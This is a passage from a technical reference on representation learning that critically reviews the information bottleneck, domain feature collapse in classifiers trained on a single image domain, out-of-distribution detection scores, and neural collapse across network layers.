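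Unlike invertible networks, ordinary ones can discard detail through strides, pooling and rectification. Spiridonov and colleagues found that, in most networks, a linear decoder recovers less of a layer's input in the later layers. However, Geiger reports that wide and convolutional layers often separate every image in a dataset even after binning, including in networks with excellent accuracy, and concludes that minimality appears unnecessary for good performance.

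### Nuisances that never varied in training

Even a perfectly minimal layer may respond strongly to a new nuisance, because I(z; x) depends on the distribution of images. Suppose every training photograph shows clear weather, and a layer's two features are the class number and five times the fog density. The second feature is always zero in training, so the layer holds only the 3.32 bits that identify the class and is both minimal and sufficient. In a photograph with fog density 1, the second feature rises to 5.

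On an even mix of clear and foggy pictures, the same layer holds 4.32 bits. It is still sufficient, and the one surplus bit encodes whether the picture is foggy. Achille and Soatto's bound is correct for the mixture, but training did not affect the surplus there.

In a short remark on new data, Achille and Soatto assume only that the representation is still sufficient for the test pictures, which need not follow the training distribution. The example above meets this condition but still reveals the fog completely. Their limit on noisy weights should transfer better, since it depends more on the network than on the pictures, but a limit of 2,400 bits cannot rule out one bit about fog.

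The bottleneck therefore explains insensitivity to nuisances that varied in training, such as the brightness of web photographs. It does not predict how a classifier trained on images from a hospital's only scanner will respond to images from a second scanner. The extreme case is training on a single kind of image, which some researchers link to "domain feature collapse".

### Binary networks, where the information is finite

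In the best recent test, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1, which keeps the information in those layers finite. A layer of ten such units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible output patterns, and its information about the input equals the entropy of those patterns. They can estimate this entropy reliably for up to ten units from 10,000 images, and for up to seven units from the roughly 800 test inputs of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. In wider layers, nearly every input gets its own output pattern, so the estimate rises to log₂ N, where N is the number of inputs, regardless of the true value.

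This criticism also applies to the earlier *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), which avoided infinite information by rounding each activation to a fixed number of levels. On Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, its hidden layers showed compression with tanh activations but not with ReLU. Nothnagel and Geiger object that eight 8-bit units have about 10¹⁹ possible activation patterns, and that a reliable estimate would need around 10³⁵ samples.

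Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets: the original task, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They measured how far a layer's information fell from its peak to its average over the last 50 of 3,000 passes through the data. The fall was at least 25 per cent in most of the experiments that varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

One network for classifying handwritten digits came close to a minimal representation. Its last hidden layer had ten units and could have encoded ten bits, but after training it encoded only slightly more than 3.32 bits, the amount needed to distinguish ten equally likely digits. The network's accuracy was 96.8 per cent. The layer mostly produced one of only ten patterns, the same number as there are digits, so it could encode almost nothing about the slant or thickness of the strokes.

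Other details fit the theory less well. In the networks whose training is shown, information about the input was highest after the first pass, when the weights and the patterns they produced were still nearly random. The later fall was therefore a move away from a random code rather than the second phase, after fitting, that the theory describes. In a small network trained to classify clothing, the last layer first lost information and later regained some. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, information about the input fell before the network had learned much about the label, and accuracy reached only 53.3 per cent.

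A smaller surplus also did not reliably go with better performance. The rank correlation between a layer's final information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one network design on digits to +0.86 for another on clothing. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that one reason is that a layer can lose information either by dropping what is irrelevant or by failing to learn the task. All the layers with reliable estimates were also very narrow. The penultimate layer of a typical ResNet has 512 or 2,048 continuous features, and nobody can yet measure its information in this way.

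### Newer measures of compression

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) responds to the dispute with a complexity term that no longer measures the information a hidden layer holds about the input. The new term measures how much each input feature reveals on its own about the network's correct predictions, and how much all the other features reveal without it. The term is low when the network relies on synergy, which is information available only from several features together.

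With the standard measure, they found compression for tanh but not for ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus or swish, while their own measure showed it for all five. Compression also appeared in ResNets of 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, and in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify news headlines. They used binning for the estimates, and for the ResNets they first reduced each image to 50 components. They also proved that their objective is an upper bound on the original one if the network classifies every training example correctly.

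The new term can fall without any layer losing information. For example, if a network receives two random binary inputs and copies the first, the new complexity term is 0.5 bits, ignoring the weighting factor and assuming the predictions are correct. If the network instead outputs 1 exactly when the inputs differ, the term is zero because either input alone provides no information about the output. In both cases, the output contains one bit of information about the pair of inputs. Westphal and colleagues may have found a better description of how networks learn, but their results do not directly show whether late layers discard information about fog.

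Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for compression in large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one). For these models, the input is the preceding text, the target is what follows, and the irrelevant part is whatever in the input does not help predict the target. They followed OLMo2, a family of models with published intermediate versions, through training. To estimate information, they scaled the features to unit length, softly assigned them to random directions, and averaged the resulting entropies over all layers.

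In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the target rose first, and information about the input began to fall around the time the prediction loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not compress and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Across 47 open models, the ratio of information about the target to information about the input correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52).

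This is the two-phase pattern that Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted, at a far larger scale than in the early experiments. It is less clear what the pattern implies about nuisances. Shrinking features can't explain the lower estimate, because the features are scaled to unit length, but features that cluster in direction would still lower it. Conklin and colleagues describe their figures as relative to a sample of text and useful for comparing models, not as the true entropy. Averaging over layers also hides whether late layers compress more than early ones.

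### What should change with the labels

If the bottleneck explanation is right, a layer discards information that is irrelevant to the label, so relabeling the same pictures should change what it discards. A network trained to name the animal should discard information about the weather, and training it to name the weather instead should reverse this. If the labels distinguish "dog in fog" from "dog in clear air", fog is no longer a nuisance, and the network has to keep information about it. A network trained on finer classes should also keep more information, because identifying one of 100 equally likely breeds takes 6.64 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for one of ten equally likely species.

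Two experiments qualitatively agree with this. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, the properties that became harder to decode depended on whether the target was shape, texture or colour. Achille and Soatto trained networks with noisy weights to recognise 40 attributes of faces, then trained a second network to reconstruct the faces from the features. As they increased the penalty on information in the weights, the reconstructions kept the original hair colour, sex and expression but had different backgrounds and hairstyles.

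However, the bottleneck objective does not explain why one irrelevant property survives while another disappears. In the networks of Thorat and colleagues, the final readout accuracy for location, scale and orientation was 84.9 per cent, which implies at least 0.39 bits about each property on average, whereas a minimal representation would hold none. The networks also used these properties to recognise the object. Information that is irrelevant to the label can still help a network compute the label, but the bottleneck objective does not account for this because it scores each representation only by what it contains.

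## Training on a single kind of image

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, trained a classifier only on microscope slides of colon tissue and tested whether its highest class probability could be used to detect photographs of house numbers. The two kinds of image look very different, but a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the house numbers also flagged 63.5 per cent of ordinary slides.

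Images that share a sensor, subject or style form a domain. Yang and colleagues explain the failure with the information bottleneck. They argue that if every training image comes from one domain, the domain never varies and so carries no information about the class, and training discards all the information that would reveal it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let x_y be the part of an image that determines its class and x_d the part that reveals its domain, such as the stain and texture of a slide. Yang and colleagues prove that if the features z are sufficient for the label y and minimise the bottleneck objective, then

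I(x_d; z) = 0

The result also follows directly from Achille and Soatto's bound, because x_d is a nuisance and the ideal solution keeps no information beyond what it needs to predict the label.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The features reach the exact minimum of the bottleneck objective, which ordinary training does not optimise.
- The features are a noiseless function of the image and keep everything it reveals about the label.
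- The image consists of two statistically independent parts, one of which determines the class on its own.
- Every training image has the same domain label.

The last assumption is a problem because the proofs exclude variables with zero entropy, meaning those that never vary, and a domain label with only one value has zero entropy. If x_d never varies either, then I(x_d; z) is zero for any features, even the raw pixels, so the theorem implies nothing about training. If x_d does vary, as the strength of a stain varies from slide to slide, the theorem does constrain the features, but only in how they reflect differences among slides. In both cases, the theorem doesn't determine how the features respond to a house number, just as a layer that is minimal on clear photographs may still respond strongly to fog.

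Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and they use Fano's inequality to cover partial loss. Suppose half the inputs come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, and a detector uses z to guess which is which. If d is the domain label and e the detector's error rate, the inequality becomes

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(z; d)

where H_b(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If the features hold only 0.1 bits about the domain, no detector can have an error rate below about 32 per cent. Read the other way, a detector that makes few errors proves that the features hold a lot of information. A detector that makes many errors proves very little, because it may be using good features badly.

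### Eleven narrow datasets

The experiment used 11 datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, leaf diseases, rocks, butterflies, playing cards and yoga poses. For each one, Yang and colleagues withheld a third of the classes, trained on the rest, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. They then tested whether detectors could flag the withheld classes and, separately, images from other domains: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places, chest X-rays and three collections of everyday objects.

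They trained the classifiers in three ways. First, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, meaning they took a network already trained on ImageNet and continued training it on the narrow dataset. Second, they fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer first trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. Third, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together. For comparison, they also measured nearest-neighbour distances in the features of a "frozen" DINOv2, one with no fine-tuning.

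The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of the unusual ones. The averages leave out the rock dataset, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Features | Score | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 38.9 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 25.8 | 64.4 |
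| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 16.2 | 59.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 18.5 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbours | 32.9 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 34.7 | 62.3 |
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 0.9 | 79.7 |

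The frozen features are almost perfect at recognising another domain, but worse than all the trained classifiers at recognising a new class within the same domain. This is plausible because a network that never learned to tell tissues apart represents a new type of tissue much like the old ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their filter measures how far each image lies from the training images in the frozen features. It flags the image if that distance is greater than for 99 per cent of the training images, and otherwise passes it to a detector that uses the fine-tuned classifier. With nearest neighbours on the ResNet-50, the filter cut FPR95 on other domains from 25.8 to 2.5 per cent and barely changed it on withheld classes. The filter did badly on rocks (52.5 per cent), partly because that dataset contains unusual images, such as one of a marble kitchen countertop,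 which raise the threshold.

The filter is useful, but it cannot show that fine-tuning erased any information. It adds a second network, which would help even if the first network still had the information and its detector had failed to use it.

A house number shown to a tissue classifier is a new class of object as well as a new kind of image, so none of these tests isolates nuisance shift. A test on the same types of tissue from a different scanner would isolate it better.

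### How much of the failure lies in the score

Yang and colleagues computed softmax confidence and the two distances from the same layer. They used OpenOOD's default detectors, and Zhang and colleagues document that the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors both take the penultimate features. Softmax confidence comes from the class scores, which the linear classifier computes from those same features.

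Replacing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 on the ResNet-50 from 38.9 to 16.2 per cent without changing the network's weights, so the score must have caused that part of the failure. We would expect this because the colon classifier has six training classes, and its probabilities therefore depend on at most five of the 2,048 feature directions.

Fano's inequality expresses the same point in bits. The figures here were calculated for this reference, assuming an even mix of ordinary images and images from other domains. An FPR95 of 38.9 per cent means an average error of about 22 per cent, which implies that the features carry at least 0.24 bits about the domain. The Mahalanobis result implies at least 0.51 bits in the same features, and the frozen DINOv2 result implies at least 0.81 bits in its own. The first figure therefore understates how much domain information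 the features contain. The second may also understate it, but it does show that the features retain some of that information.

Yang and colleagues concede most of this. In their discussion, they say they neither measured I(x_d; z) nor proved it to be zero. They also accept that it could be large while detection remains poor. In places, though, they write as if poor detection implied little information.

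The results for individual domains depend a lot on the choice of score. The table gives FPR95 for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue. The ReAct score caps unusually large features before computing the class scores.

| Images to detect | Softmax confidence | ReAct | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 38.2 | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| House numbers | 63.5 | 77.2 | 15.6 |
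| Textures | 96.1 | 74.2 | 13.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |

The paper's abstract gives 53 per cent for digits, but that figure is the softmax average over all eight sets. Yang and colleagues cite ReAct's 41 per cent on chest X-rays as evidence that the collapse affects even nearby medical domains, but plain softmax confidence, computed from the same features, identified them almost without error.

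Other work also finds that detectors fail to use some of the information in the features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes between features that do not separate ordinary from unusual images and irrelevant features that interfere with detection. To estimate the effect of the second problem in 12 models, with ImageNet as the ordinary data, it reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, using the unusual images to choose them. The Mahalanobis distance on these components clearly beat the best realistic detector. A real detector could not use the unusual images this way, but the features evidently contained more information than the usual scores extracted. Scaling features to unit length, as Müller and Hein proposed, also consistently improved Mahalanobis detection across 44 ImageNet models, again without changing the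 networks.

The score can't fully explain these results, though. A follow-up from the same group, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), applied the Mahalanobis distance to DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over eight narrow datasets, FPR95 on other domains was 1.09 per cent with the frozen features and 22.30 per cent with the fine-tuned ones. The architecture, the initial training and the score were the same, so fine-tuning must have changed the features in a way that hurts distance-based detection. This comparison is cleaner than the one between a ResNet-50 and frozen DINOv2, which also differ in the variety of their earlier training data. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) likewise reports that the distance's performance can shift substantially with pretraining data and fine-tuning.

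Fine-tuning, then, demonstrably reduces the distance between ordinary and unusual images to some extent. Neither of the two papers tested whether the difference also becomes less decodable from the features, though this is easy to test. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) describes a suitable method, a linear probe trained on a small sample of ordinary and unusual images. If such a probe separated slides from house numbers almost perfectly in the fine-tuned features, that would refute the claim that the information had gone.

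### Why would training remove a property that never varied?

Training weakens the response to a nuisance that varies, such as brightness, because that response causes errors. The response to a property that never varies during training causes no such errors, so the classification loss does not weaken it. The rest of the update rule determines what happens to that response. The following derivation is original to this reference.

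Let the first layer multiply the input x by a weight matrix W. For a batch of training images x_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is Σ δ_i x_iᵀ, where δ_i describes how the loss changes with the layer's outputs for image i. Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of plain stochastic gradient descent is

W_new = (1 − ηλ)·W − η·Σ δ_i x_iᵀ

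Now take a direction u that is absent from the data, so that x_iᵀu = 0 for every training image. Multiplying both sides by u makes the sum vanish:

W_new·u = (1 − ηλ)·W·u

After T steps, the layer's response to u is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial value. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, each step removes 0.005 per cent of the remaining response, and about 13.5 per cent of the initial response is left after 40,000 steps. Without weight decay, the response stays at its initial value however long training lasts.

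*Beyond the Class Subspace* contains a linear model consistent with this, in which a penalty on large weights also causes the removal. When the penalty is added to the loss, the best solution ignores every direction unrelated to the class, because responding to one would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

"Absent" is a stricter condition than "constant". If every training image has the same yellowish tint, the inputs have a component along that tint, and training updates the weights along it like any others. These weights add a constant to each feature, and training may strengthen or weaken the response to a bluish tint more or less by accident. Exactly absent directions are also rare in a convolutional network, because its first layer takes in small patches. In ResNet-50, a patch has 7 by 7 positions and three colours, or 147 numbers. If the training images are grey, with three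 equal colour channels, 49 numbers determine the patch and the remaining 98 directions, which represent colour, are absent. With colour photographs, every direction will probably have at least one patch with a component along it.

The derivation also covers only the first layer. Training keeps adjusting the later layers to improve classification, which may amplify or suppress what the first layer passes on.

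Weight decay does not seem to be the main cause of these results. The 13.5 per cent figure applies to plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. Yang and colleagues instead used momentum of 0.9, which speeds up the decay about tenfold, and a learning rate that fell gradually to near zero, which slows it by about half. They trained for 300 passes in batches of 256. By a rough estimate, a classifier trained this way on the 1,245 rock images in the follow-up would keep about 69 per cent of its response to an absent direction, while one trained on the 108,060 kidney images would keep practically none. If weight decay were the main cause, other domains should therefore be easier to detect with the rock classifier. They were harder to detect, as the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 on other domains of 46.5 per cent for rocks and 3.7 per cent for kidney tissue.

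This is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, with 1,245 images and 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the detector has to use a substitute to compute the score.

### Guidance from a broader network

In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues shift the emphasis from information to geometry. They argue that training on one domain largely confines the features to the few directions that separate the classes, with little variation in other directions, whether or not the images come from that domain. They measure this by effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the features' variance is spread. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. For the colon classifier, with six training classes and 2,048 features, it was 5.2. The exceptions were waste (effective rank 79) and rocks (308),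 whose images vary a great deal within each class.

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses frozen DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image they take the teacher's features, subtract the mean and remove the directions that separate the class means. What remains describes how images differ for reasons other than class. A small extra network has to predict the direction of this remainder from the classifier's penultimate features, and the training loss becomes

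classification loss + λ·(1 − cosine similarity between prediction and remainder)

where λ, here a weighting factor set to 1, has nothing to do with weight decay. After training, they discard the teacher and the extra network, so the finished classifier costs no more to run than before.

On the ResNet-50, average FPR95 on other domains across the eight datasets fell from 25.55 to 13.94 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance and from 51.31 to 42.18 per cent with softmax confidence. (The paper's results for individual datasets imply a smaller drop for the Mahalanobis distance, from about 22.5 to 15.6 per cent.) FPR95 on withheld classes also fell with the Mahalanobis distance, from 70.12 to 59.07 per cent.

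Since the architecture, the training images and the score stayed the same, the improvement confirms that part of the problem lies in the features. But ordinary training may not have erased the domain. The extra loss would also help if the ordinary classifier had kept the information in directions too faint for the score to use, because it would make those directions stronger. Two results suggest that the classifier did keep it there. Even before the remedy, images from other domains had more energy outside the main class directions than ordinary images did, in 28 of 30 runs on the six strongly compressed datasets and in all ten runs on the other two. And on kidney tissue, where the effective rank was only 5.3, the Mahalanobis distance reached its 3.7 per cent while the energy score, which depends only on the class scores, was at 79.2. The Mahalanobis distance gives a small movement more weight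 in directions where ordinary features hardly vary.

The remedy barely helped a fine-tuned DINOv2, whose FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance fell from 22.30 to 21.46 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher and student were too alike for the teacher to add anything. But the student started with the teacher's own features, which had an FPR95 of 1.09 per cent, so one might have expected guidance towards them to preserve most of that advantage. I think a more likely reason, untested as far as I know, is that the teacher's targets come only from training images. A network can learn to reproduce the differences between slides in those targets without keeping images of house numbers far from the slides in feature space.

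Effective rank does not predict detection well either. For yoga poses, guidance raised it from 4.5 to 47.0, yet the Mahalanobis FPR95 worsened slightly, from 30.2 to 31.7 per cent. The rock classifier had by far the least compressed features before the remedy, but its Mahalanobis result was the second worst, after food. This weak relationship bears on the third explanation, neural collapse, which Yang and colleagues regard as the extreme form of the same compression.

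## Neural collapse and how far back in the network it reaches

Neural collapse, the third explanation, is a more extreme regularity than the compression of tissue classifiers into a few directions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. The networks stopped making mistakes on the training images long before the end, and Papyan and colleagues call the rest of training the terminal phase.

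### Four properties

Let h be an image's penultimate features, μ_c the mean of these features over the training images of class c, μ_G the mean of the class means, and C the number of classes. The within-class covariance Σ_W averages (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images. The between-class covariance Σ_B averages (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. In the terminal phase, four things happen together:

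- **NC1:** Σ_W approaches zero, so the features of each class gather at their mean.
- **NC2:** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- **NC3:** The classifier's weight vector for each class comes to point along that class's centred mean, with the same scale factor for every class.
- **NC4:** The classifier's choice, the class with the largest w_c·h + b_c, becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_c‖.

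The cosine in NC2 follows from the centring. The centred means add up to zero. If each has length one and every pair is separated by the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)cos θ, which is zero only if cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three and about 96 for ten. The means form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle to C points and needs C − 1 dimensions. ViT-B/16 has fewer features than that on ImageNet, so it cannot satisfy NC2 exactly.

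Papyan and colleagues prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the linear classifier is the least-squares or the maximum-margin solution for its features.

### What NC1 counts

To track the collapse, Papyan and colleagues computed

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The pseudo-inverse Σ_B⁺ inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. The table uses two invented pictures of dogs and two of cats, with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

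| State | Dogs | Cats | NC1 | tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | (1.5, 1), (0.5, −1) | (−0.5, 1), (−1.5, −1) | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| All deviations ten times smaller | (1.05, 0.1), (0.95, −0.1) | (−0.95, 0.1), (−1.05, −0.1) | 0.00125 | 0.0125 |
| Only the first feature collapsed | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

In the last row NC1 is zero, although the second feature varies as much as before. If that feature encodes fog, this is perfect factorization, and a probe could recover the weather without error. A fall in NC1 under this formula therefore doesn't prove that the features of a class have gathered at a point. The plain ratio of traces in the last column counts variation in every direction. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) reported in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that this ratio also fell close to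 zero on the training images in many of their networks, so trained networks often do more than factorize.

### Why training continues to pull features together

Cross-entropy loss stays above zero even after training error reaches zero. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 2 points above the other for one dog image and 4 points above it for another. The losses are 0.127 and 0.018, and the gradient on the first image's scores is almost seven times as large. With enough further training, the first image's lead catches up with the second's. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the process is gradual and begins before the terminal phase.

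This push affects only directions that the classifier uses. Most theory uses the unconstrained features model to explain why variation also shrinks in the other directions. This model treats the penultimate features of every training image as numbers that can take any value, and minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the features and the classifier's weights. Replacing every dog's features with the dogs' average cannot raise the average loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the features for a fixed classifier. It also lowers the penalty unless the features were already equal. In the first row of the table, the mean squared length of the dogs' features would drop from 2.25 to 1. The best solution therefore has no variation within a class, which is NC1.

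The images play no part in this argument, which is its weakness. A real network cannot choose the features of each picture separately, because all pictures pass through the same weights, and weight decay penalises those weights, not the features. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, the first proof that covers the training of a whole network. Their networks end in at least two linear layers, with weight matrices V and then W, and NC1 follows from two conditions:

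- The outputs are close to the target labels.
- The two layers are nearly balanced, meaning WᵀW ≈ VVᵀ.

If the outputs barely vary within a class, the features also barely vary in any direction that W uses. Balance between the layers, meaning that WᵀW is close to VVᵀ, limits variation in the other directions. Suppose W = (1, 0), so that the output depends only on the first feature. Then WᵀW has a single non-zero entry, and exact balance forces the second row of V to be zero, which makes the second feature zero for every input. Gradient descent in very small steps leaves the difference between WᵀW and VVᵀ unchanged, but weight decay shrinks it and so produces the balance.

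Jacot and colleagues prove that training reaches this state, assuming that the first layer has at least as many units as there are training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10). From the second layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which rules out ordinary ReLU. They also assume squared error instead of cross-entropy, and particular starting weights. Proving NC2 and NC3 requires further assumptions, such as that training gets close to the best possible solution.

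*Neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularized ResNets and Transformers*, a later paper cited in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), states its result in its title. That result brings the theory closer to networks in use, but proving that collapse is optimal does not by itself show that training reaches it. Jacot and colleagues also mention a negative result for an unconstrained features model with several layers, so the theory does not guarantee in general that collapse reaches back beyond the last layer.

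### A constant factor per layer

Measurements do find partial collapse further back. In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, He and Su (2022) computed D = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺), which is C times NC1, at every layer of trained networks. They found that it falls by a roughly constant factor per layer:

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. At that rate, D halves about every three and a half layers and would fall to roughly 2 per cent of its starting value over 19 layers. Across nine such networks, the correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger. The pattern appeared in the 20-layer network after about 100 passes through the data. Before training, D may rise with depth.

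The law did not appear without batch normalisation, held in residual networks only from block to block, and failed for the language model BERT. D would also fall if layers merely turned the variation within a class away from the directions that separate the classes, because D uses the pseudo-inverse.

*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, in networks without activation functions, the ratio of traces falls at least geometrically from layer to layer if the weights are suitably balanced. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the ratio of depth to width controls the decline in a related linear model. Neither result fully accounts for He and Su's law, because He and Su consider the activation function essential to it and note that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged.

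In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) looked for all four properties in earlier layers. They called a layer collapsed if variation within classes made up less than about a fifth of the total variance, a much looser standard than Σ_W → 0. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on four small image datasets each had a layer after which all layers met this standard. The class means came close to a simplex only in the deepest layers.

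They also tested whether the collapsed layers had learned anything specific. In a ten-layer network trained on images of digits or clothing, they fixed the weights of layers 7 to 10 to simplex matrices and trained only the layers below. This did not reduce accuracy, but fixing earlier layers as well did.

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) used a weaker criterion in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*. They defined "effective depth" as the first layer at which choosing the nearest class mean classifies almost all the training images correctly. The first row of the table above meets this criterion, though its features are far from collapsed. Once networks were deep enough, adding layers left the effective depth about the same. The effective depth increased when more of the training labels were random, so a harder task leaves fewer layers to push already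 separable classes further apart.

### The tunnel

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) call these surplus layers a tunnel. In *The Tunnel Effect*, they trained a linear probe on each layer and looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95 or 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Training images | Layer reaching 95 per cent | Layer reaching 98 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
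| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In VGG-19, more than half the layers add almost nothing to accuracy. These layers, called the tunnel, still change the features: those within each class move closer together, the class means move apart, and the number of directions with appreciable variance falls to about the number of classes. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra layers only made it longer. The tunnel was shorter when there were more classes.

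The tunnel harms transfer to new tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained probes to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The probes usually did best on the last layer before the tunnel, and their accuracy then fell along with the number of directions. They describe this as poor out-of-distribution generalisation, but the new images belong to new classes, so the result is evidence about semantic shift, not about nuisance shifts such as fog or a different camera.

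The tunnel also differs from neural collapse. In VGG-19, the deep layers' features shrank to about ten directions within the first 75 training steps, long before the terminal phase. Features can be confined to a few directions and still vary a great deal along them. A low count also doesn't mean that the features have stopped varying in other directions, because Masarczyk and colleagues ignored directions with less than a thousandth of the largest variance. A nuisance could move the features by 3 per cent of the largest standard deviation and not be counted.

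### Larger networks and transformers

Most of these results come from small networks and easy images. In *Are all layers created equal* (2025), Zhou, Jiang and Zhu extended the measurements to ImageNet, using ResNets of up to 152 layers and Swin transformers, which process images in local windows. For each pair of classes, they divided the average variance within the two classes by the squared distance between the class means. Collapse increased with depth in both architectures, but it increased fastest in the last layers rather than at the constant rate that He and Su found. The rate was close to constant for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

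In ResNets of 50 or more layers trained on CIFAR images, collapse increased in the early layers, stalled in the middle ones and resumed near the end. Additional depth mostly lengthened the plateau and added little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 95.55 per cent and ResNet-152 reached 95.58. *Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* may reconcile the two patterns. In its model, the amounts of noise and nonlinearity determine whether all layers contribute equally to separating the classes or whether shallow or deep layers contribute more.

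Collapse progressed more slowly from layer to layer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and more slowly still on ImageNet. The datasets differ in difficulty as well as number of classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having many classes. Transformers collapsed more than ResNets on ImageNet and less on CIFAR.

There is less evidence for language models. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained transformers of at most eight layers to predict the next token and found that NC1 fell during training. Large language models may not reach collapse. Hui and colleagues point out that a model trained for less than one pass through its data never fits its training set, so there is no reason to expect it to collapse on that set.

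### New images and finer classes

All four properties describe training images, so a network could satisfy them by memorising, although Papyan and colleagues did check NC4 on test images. Hui and colleagues therefore also measured within-class variation on test images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it approached zero on the training set but levelled off well above zero on the test set. They found a similar gap in every combination of network and dataset they tried. Some networks, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, kept noticeable variation even on training images.

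Researchers interviewed for AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) did report collapse on test data, at a much slower rate. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Hui and colleagues require the variation within classes to vanish with unlimited training on a training set of fixed size, and they argue that the strongest version of collapse on new images is impossible. If ten training images were enough to send every new image to the point for its correct class, ten images would be enough to build a perfect classifier. More data does reduce the variation on new images. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test images varied less within their classes and training images varied more.

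Complete collapse would also erase every distinction finer than the labels. Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If it mapped every new image to one of two points, no classifier using those points could name the right kind more than 20 per cent of the time. When they trained networks on two such groups and fine-tuned them on the finer classes, the networks that had collapsed more on the training images did worse.

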